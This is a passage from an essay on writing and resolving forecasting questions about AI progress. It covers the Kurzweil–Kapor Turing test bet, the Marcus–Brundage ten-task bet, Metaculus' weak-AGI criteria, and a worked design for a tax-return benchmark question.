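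The council would instead consider whether someone using 2020 technology and a stated budget could have built the program. Forecasters would then have to guess what the experts would think rather than who might take an interest in Othello. Parallel's wording also required more than 95% confidence for a yes, so a council that thought success 90% likely would have to rule no.

Parallel suggested choosing at random which members would vote on each question, which makes it harder for forecasters to tailor their forecasts to one judge's views. But the members were volunteers, and Parallel would decide which requests to meet if there were too many, so a question writer needed a promise of a ruling before forecasting opened. Metaculus' resolution councils carry less risk of leaving a question without a ruling because the site appoints named people to a particular question. There is little public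 evidence about how accurately either kind of council rules on AI, so the terms of long-running bets are a better guide to what can go wrong.

### Kurzweil and Kapor's rules for a Turing test

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, to be paid to the winner's charity (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*).

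Turing left open how long the conversations should last and how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out rules that fill in these details:

- Kurzweil and Kapor, or people acting for them, choose a third person to join them on a committee. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses someone.
- The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, who are strangers to the judges and try to come across as human.
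- Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The candidates may invent their life stories.
- Each judge says whether each candidate is human, then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

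Even a perfect imitation would often fail, because it would meet the ranking condition only about 56% of the time. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart and rank them at random, the computer's median rank is 3 or 4 half the time, which always meets the condition. A median of 2 occasionally meets it too, which adds about six percentage points.

A full session has at least three of these trials, and the rules don't say how to combine them, so the result is unclear if a computer passes one trial and fails two. Suppose each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, so that meeting the ranking condition is enough to pass. In three trials the perfect imitation would pass at least once 92% of the time, at least twice 59% of the time and all three times 18% of the time. The committee has the power to decide how the trials combine, and it should do so before the interviews,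 because afterwards any choice might decide the bet.

The procedure's main advantage is that someone is required to carry it out. Anyone who wants an early session must usually pay for it, but the rules provide for a final one in 2029. On Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the creator told traders that no other Turing test would affect the outcome.

Forecasts may also be higher when a test is guaranteed to take place. In October 2025, the community forecast on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) was 85%. At about the same time, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029 and an upper quartile of October 2033, which implies a 50% to 75% chance before 2030. The forecasters and criteria differ, but one likely reason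 for the gap is that nobody is obliged to organise the second test.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet that leaves far more to its judges. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The terms that Marcus and Brundage published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* divide the tasks into three levels:

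- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably produce bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for someone who isn't an expert.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert published proofs into a form that a program can check.

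Even if AI passes all six of the easier tasks, Brundage needs it to pass two of the last four to win. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At these odds Brundage breaks even with a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000). The two men chose the odds to reflect Brundage's confidence and warn readers not to infer Marcus's from them.

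A task counts in the bet if someone could have got AI to do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody tried. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems are not. The judges could run a test for the novel, but for the Nobel-calibre discovery they would have to decide whether a system could have found something that nobody has found, and scientists often need years to recognise how important a discovery is.

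Most of the tasks have no pass mark. Marcus and Brundage added one for the proof conversion task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. To pass, the AI now has to convert the proofs in all 20 of 20 papers from different areas. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would pass 82% of the time. The amendment also limits how much extra material a proof may rely on, but gives the number of pages as "TBA".

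The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage are to choose them by mutual agreement, but the terms don't name the judges or specify what happens if the two disagree. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided that problem by giving the Long Now Foundation the final choice of judges.

The bet is still open, and because the terms allow months for deliberation, a ruling may not come until 2028. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. A market listed in September 2025 on the page for Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that AI would solve more than four of the tasks that year. Both figures predate the models released in 2026, so they are weak evidence of Brundage's chances now.

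### Metaculus' four tests for weakly general AI

Since January 2020, Metaculus users have been forecasting the date in Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The question avoids a general definition of intelligence by listing four tests. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, gives them in full. A single system must be able to:

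- succeed "reliably" at a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", an award in a former chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where common sense is needed to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
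- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick said on X in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four requirements and only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. It cautions that independent confirmation varies from test to test.

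| Test | Evidence Mollick cited | What the question also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | A Loebner-style contest, passed "reliably" |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | 90% on a robust set, such as Winogrande |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | Page images and fewer than ten SAT exams in training |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None | All 24 rooms within 100 hours of play |

The Turing test is the most doubtful of his three. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that such results come from short text conversations with strangers who weren't recruited to be adversarial. GPT-4.5 also failed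 without the persona, and people familiar with language models were better at detecting them.

The Loebner finals were much harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 format, in which each of four expert judges had 25 minutes to question one program and one person. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The judges could look for a weak point and keep returning to it. Too much ability could also give a program away. The creator of the 2018 winner said, for example, that knowing Norway's exact population would seem less human than having no idea.

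By this standard, nothing could pass "reliably". If a program is indistinguishable from a person, each judge has a 50% chance of choosing it as the human, so it fools at least two of the four judges 69% of the time and wins silver in three contests in a row only 32% of the time. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of a harder Metaculus question, also uses the word "reliably" but requires only one demonstration.

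The phrase "of the type" doesn't settle the format either, because the contest changed over the years. For the first contest, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the organisers recruited ten judges from the public through a newspaper advertisement and restricted the conversations to give the programs a chance. Metaculus' administrators have said they interpret the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Nobody can now win the actual prize, because the contest was last held in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened in 2021 and resolved as "Ambiguous" in 2025.

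The SAT and Winograd tests are surely within the ability of current models, since companies have reported gold-level scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the models may not meet the test conditions, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen ten or more SAT exams, and developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check. For the Atari game, the best related evidence is GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, though a model that can work out a puzzle's rules may still mistime a jump in an arcade game.

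The same system also has to pass all four tests, and Mollick's three successes came from three models. The system must be "unified" enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement excludes a collection of specialised programs joined just for the tests, but it is less clear whether it excludes a chatbot that writes and trains its own game-playing program.

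A system qualifies if someone demonstrates it passing all four tests, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. This is a weaker panel than Kurzweil and Kapor's, because one person holds a vote and selects the other two voters. The question resolves to the date the public first heard about the system and its capabilities. A panel meeting in 2028 could therefore pick a date in 2026, so forecasters have to allow for the possibility that the event has already happened.

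The Decoder reports that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042 and, about a year after that, January 2026. Since then, the forecast date has been pushed back. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' question page showed April 2027, Anthony's question showed October 2027 two months later, and Metaculus' list of questions on AGI showed 23 August 2028 in July 2026. The date was pushed back by about 16 months over those 11 months, even though models improved quickly. It seems more likely that forecasters realised how little reason anyone has to run these four tests than that they became more pessimistic about the Atari game.

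### The letter and the intent of the criteria

Suppose a developer demonstrates a system that passes all four tests but admits that its training data included eleven SAT exams. The system fails the criteria as written. The limit on such exams was presumably meant to stop a system from memorising the answers, and a newly written exam would prevent that just as well. A committee that follows the intent of the question could therefore accept the system.

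The best argument for applying the criteria literally is that the text is the only thing all the forecasters had in common. Someone who noticed the limit on SAT exams and forecast a late date answered the question as written. If the committee waives the limit, that person loses points to others who ignored it. Waivers also let judges reach the answer they already favour.

The best argument for ruling by intent is that nobody writing in 2020 could foresee how companies would train models in 2026. A question about general AI is no use to readers if it stays open because of a few old exams. A literal ruling can also be unfair to forecasters, since many seem to answer the question in the title rather than the detailed criteria. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used expert consensus instead of Metaculus' strict criteria. One trader doubted that any developer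 would remove SAT questions from its training data to meet the Metaculus criteria, while another complained that the Manifold market's own criteria were very vague.

Uncertainty about whether the committee will follow the intent of the criteria or their exact wording can dominate a forecast. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of meeting the intent by some date and a 10% chance of meeting every clause. A forecaster who thinks the committee is equally likely to follow either should enter 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), which doesn't estimate the probability of either event.

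A common compromise is to follow a question's wording where it is clear and its intent where it isn't, but people disagree about what is clear. Suppose a question asks whether the US Senate will pass a particular numbered bill against buying guns on someone else's behalf, and senators move the text into another bill and pass that. Some readers would say the answer is plainly no, while others would find that answer absurd. Asking about "a bill such as" the numbered one comes closer to what people care about, but they can still disagree about how similar the new bill must be.

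Kurzweil and Kapor have a better solution, which is to allow changes only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. Turing's intent can therefore be a reason to change the procedure before a test, but the judges' votes decide the result. By contrast, the creator of Manifold's *AGI When?* calls its criteria a draft that may change to better match the spirit of the question, so traders also have to predict the edits.

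The best general rule seems to be to follow the literal wording at resolution and use intent only for announced amendments. This won't help if nobody notices a problem until the result is known. In that case, the resolver should apply a clear clause even if the result is silly, and open a new question with better wording. Metaculus still has time to address the SAT clause by opening a second version of the question that uses a newly written exam.

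### Three versions of a tax return question

The question "Will AI be able to prepare a correct tax return by the end of 2028?" leaves open the same choices as the question about translating a novel. The table splits it into three questions about American federal income tax. The feat version covers one very difficult return, the skill version covers reliable work on new returns, and the use version covers what taxpayers do.

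| | Feat version | Skill version | Use version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI prepare a correct return for one very difficult household? | Can the best AI prepare correct returns for new households dependably? | Will AI prepare at least 10% of the household returns filed in 2028? |
| System under test | Any AI system, with any tools | One system, public or private, that existed by 31 December 2028 | Any product that reads documents and decides what to enter |
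| Budget | $10,000 of computing per entry | $50 of computing and 24 hours per return | Whatever taxpayers choose to pay |
| Human help | None after the AI receives the documents | A scripted client answers factual questions | The taxpayer may answer questions and sign, but not correct entries |
| Cases | One household, sealed until 1 October 2028 | 30 households, written after forecasting closes | Returns filed between January and October 2028 |
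| Pass mark | One fully correct entry by 31 December, with up to three entries per team | 27 of 30 correct, with one attempt at each | 10% in a survey of 5,000 taxpayers |
| Judge | Three tax specialists, by majority | Three tax specialists, by majority | A named polling firm |
| Deputy | A fourth specialist | A fourth specialist | A second polling firm |
| If no test is run | No if nobody enters, annulled if the specialists never release the case | Annulled | Annulled |

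For the feat and skill versions, a return is correct if it includes every required form and each figure is within a dollar of the specialists' answer. The specialists may also accept a different answer if they agree that the law permits it. They should have no bets on the question. Forecasters expecting a yes could nominate one specialist, forecasters expecting a no could nominate another, and those two could choose the third, as in Kurzweil and Kapor's committee. The deputy should mark some practice returns beforehand.

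Tax software can already do the arithmetic on an ordinary return, so the specialists should invent a harder case, such as a household with foreign income, a share in a partnership and a business it sold halfway through the year. One correct entry is enough for a yes, so a yes becomes more likely as the number of entries grows. If 20 teams submit three entries each and every entry has an independent 5% chance of being correct, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be correct. A yes would show that AI can handle a very complicated return, but not that it would get the next one right.

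The skill version needs a rule for choosing the system. If the specialists gave several systems a turn at the 30 cases, a mediocre one could pass by luck. Instead, they can run all the candidates on ten practice cases and take only the best to the real test, which they hold in January 2029. Candidates' developers may improve their prompts during practice but not afterwards. If success on each case is independent, the chance of getting at least 27 right is:

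| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 94% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 70% | 1% |

The test separates good systems from poor ones fairly well, but a system that is right 90% of the time still fails about one test in three. A score of 27 shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 76%. Question writers should therefore use the wording "27 of 30" rather than "90% reliable".

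The question should be annulled if nobody runs the skill test, as with other conditional questions. But a sponsor who could cancel a test that looked likely to embarrass it would bias the forecast, so the money for the test should be with a third party before forecasting opens. Alternatively, the specialists could rule on whether a system would have passed, as Parallel's council might have done.

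Most of the cost is skilled labour. All three specialists should prepare each return separately and keep the case only if they agree on the answer. If they discard a quarter of the cases, they need 40 to end up with 30. At four hours per return and $150 an hour, their work costs $72,000, while the computing for the final test costs at most $1,500. Discarding cases also makes the test somewhat easier than real work, since the cases that experts disagree about are often the hard ones. The feat version is much cheaper, because preparing the answer costs $9,000 if the difficult return takes each specialist 20 hours.

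The skill version also leaves out clients who lose documents or misremember what they earned. It counts a $2 error and a $50,000 omission as equal failures, so a taxpayer worried about penalties might want a separate limit on large errors.

The use version doesn't check whether the returns are correct. An AI that gets 80% of returns right would probably fail the skill test, yet millions of people might use it because they can't see the mistakes. A perfect system might get little use if taxpayers distrust it or the government restricts it. The polling firm should wait until after the October deadline for late filers. It should also settle the question's wording in advance, because many people won't know whether their tax software counts as AI. With 5,000 responses, an estimate near 10% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, not including errors from people who misunderstand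 the question.

A writer who can't raise $72,000 could cut the skill test to ten cases with a pass mark of nine. That would lower the specialists' fees to about $24,000, but a system with an 80% success rate would pass 38% of the time instead of 12%.
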